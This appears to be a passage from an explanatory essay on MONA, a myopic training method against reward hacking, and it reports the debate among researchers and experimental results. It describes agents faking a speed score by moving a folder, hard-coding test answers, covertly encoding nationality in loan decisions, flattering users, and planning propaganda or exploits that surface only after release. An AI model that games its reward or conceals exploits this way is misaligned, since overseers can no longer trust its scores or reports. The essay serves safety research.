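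Ngo concludes that ideal approval contains no more guidance than an ideal long-term reward and is much harder to provide. To train a Go program with ordinary rewards, developers need only a rule for who won, but to train it with approval, someone has to know how good each move is. A person judging an email for approval also has to decide before the reply arrives, whereas an ordinary reward can be based on the reply.

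Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, accepted both the equivalence and the extra burden on the overseer, but argued that a small error in a reward can encourage a catastrophe, while a small error in approval probably won't. If a speed test wrongly gives 10 points in one situation, ordinary training reinforces every earlier step that helps the agent get there, whereas a mistaken approval reinforces only the step it was given for. Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which the program went round in circles collecting points, which a person approving individual actions would not have approved of.

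Ngo answered that an overseer's mistakes are connected, because an overseer who wrongly believes that an outcome is excellent will approve of every step toward it. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and the imagined propaganda might persuade them. An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail probably can't judge the opening well enough to train a good novelist.

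In his interview with Filan, Lindner replied that the novel example starts with an agent that is already scheming. Training makes small changes to an ordinary model, and he thinks the first hints of such a plan would rarely earn extra approval. Filan countered with an agent that happens to make a slightly intoxicating chemical. The overseer imagines feeling good after taking it and approves, so training favours a stronger dose. Lindner did not object to the logic of this story, but he thought such cases unlikely.

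MONA fails when the overseer can foresee the high score but not the bad way the agent would get it. An overseer who foresees neither gives the exploit no extra approval, and one who understands the exploit disapproves of it. In the web page example, an overseer with good reason to predict a perfect speed score after the agent moves the folder might give that step 4 points, and MONA would then teach the agent the exploit.

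The loan experiments support parts of both positions. Crude approval that ignored the outcome prevented the exploit, which fits Shah's argument, and the exploit returned when approval tracked the outcome, which fits Ngo's. But the task was easy enough for crude approval to produce a competent agent. Shah and Ngo disagree about tasks where crude approval wouldn't do that, and none of these experiments used one.

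### Exploits that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that the agent can carry out in one step. In the programming task, the model could write thorough tests and then a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. Lindner said that this sometimes happened, and that a penalty on long programs helped prevent it.

Sycophancy is a more important example. Lindner says the usual approval training of chatbots is already a kind of MONA, since developers typically score a single response and don't train on what the conversation leads to. That training still produced the flattery and convincing errors described earlier. Much reward-seeking has developed under this sort of training, which is a reason to doubt that MONA would remove it in general.

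The argument for MONA is that overseers can catch single-step exploits more easily, because the agent has fewer opportunities to interfere with the evaluation or reach unfamiliar situations. This argument depends heavily on the length of a step. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the agent couldn't do irreversible harm. For a task that takes a day, for example, an overseer might review the agent's approach after an hour. For a very capable agent, a safe step might be too short to be useful.

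There is also no general proof that looking less far ahead is safer. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that considers only the first reward takes the first path, one that considers the first two takes the second, and one that considers all three takes the first again. Similarly, if the set-up for an exploit happens to look good on its own, a short-sighted agent would carry it out by accident.

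### How much ability MONA gives up

Suppose the coding agent has a third possible first step, an odd reorganisation of the database that really does make the page fast. The overseer sees no point in it and gives it 0, and the honest speed score afterwards is 10. Moving the folder gets the same two scores. MONA rejects both steps because it relies only on the overseer's understanding.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less clear, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of experts might have approved it. He proposes training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to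 see how far it could surpass that amateur. Since Go has a reliable score, this would directly measure how much playing strength is lost by training this way.

There is some reason to expect agents to outperform their overseers. If training works perfectly and the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. People can also recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had themselves. Lindner, for example, finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write.

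Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is much more pessimistic in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a post about an earlier version of the idea. He accepts that the method solves a narrower problem, in which developers unknowingly reward an agent for gaining a little power and so teach it to seek more. But he thinks it could leave the most advanced AI unable to do anything significant. He assumes such AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and says his assessment might not apply to language models.

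The existing experiments can't show how much MONA reduces performance. It lowered the measured reward in the programming and loan tasks, but that reward was faulty, and the code was better and the loan decisions fairer. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for then-current systems and recommended more monitoring instead. They developed MONA for later systems whose exploits people might not be able to detect.

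### What happens inside a step

MONA changes which actions earn reward and doesn't examine the network's activations. In the loan task, it removed the reward for encoding nationality, and the researchers established from the model's decisions that the encoding was gone. They did this without finding out how the model represented nationality.

Within a step, training still rewards whatever thinking leads to a better score. Byrnes describes an agent that thinks for five hours in a way nobody can read and then proposes sending one email. If the overseer judges only the proposal, training favours planning well during those hours, including inventing new strategies and working out how the overseer will react. MONA therefore still allows far-sighted thinking, as other myopic training does.

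Every step uses the same weights, so a habit of modelling the grader that develops in one step could affect all the others. The agent may also have goals from other sources. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a "character" instilled by its developers might pursue exploits that reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA would correct this only if the exploit appeared in training and scored worse than an alternative. The agent that unlearned blocking the camera had been blocking it in every training game, so MONA had many chances to correct it. MONA could not correct a model that waited until after release to use an exploit.

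An auditor can read the training code and can also check the overseer's records to confirm that each approval came before the outcome. The auditor still needs the same tests of behaviour and activations as for any other model to learn whether the model represents its overseer and how it uses that representation.
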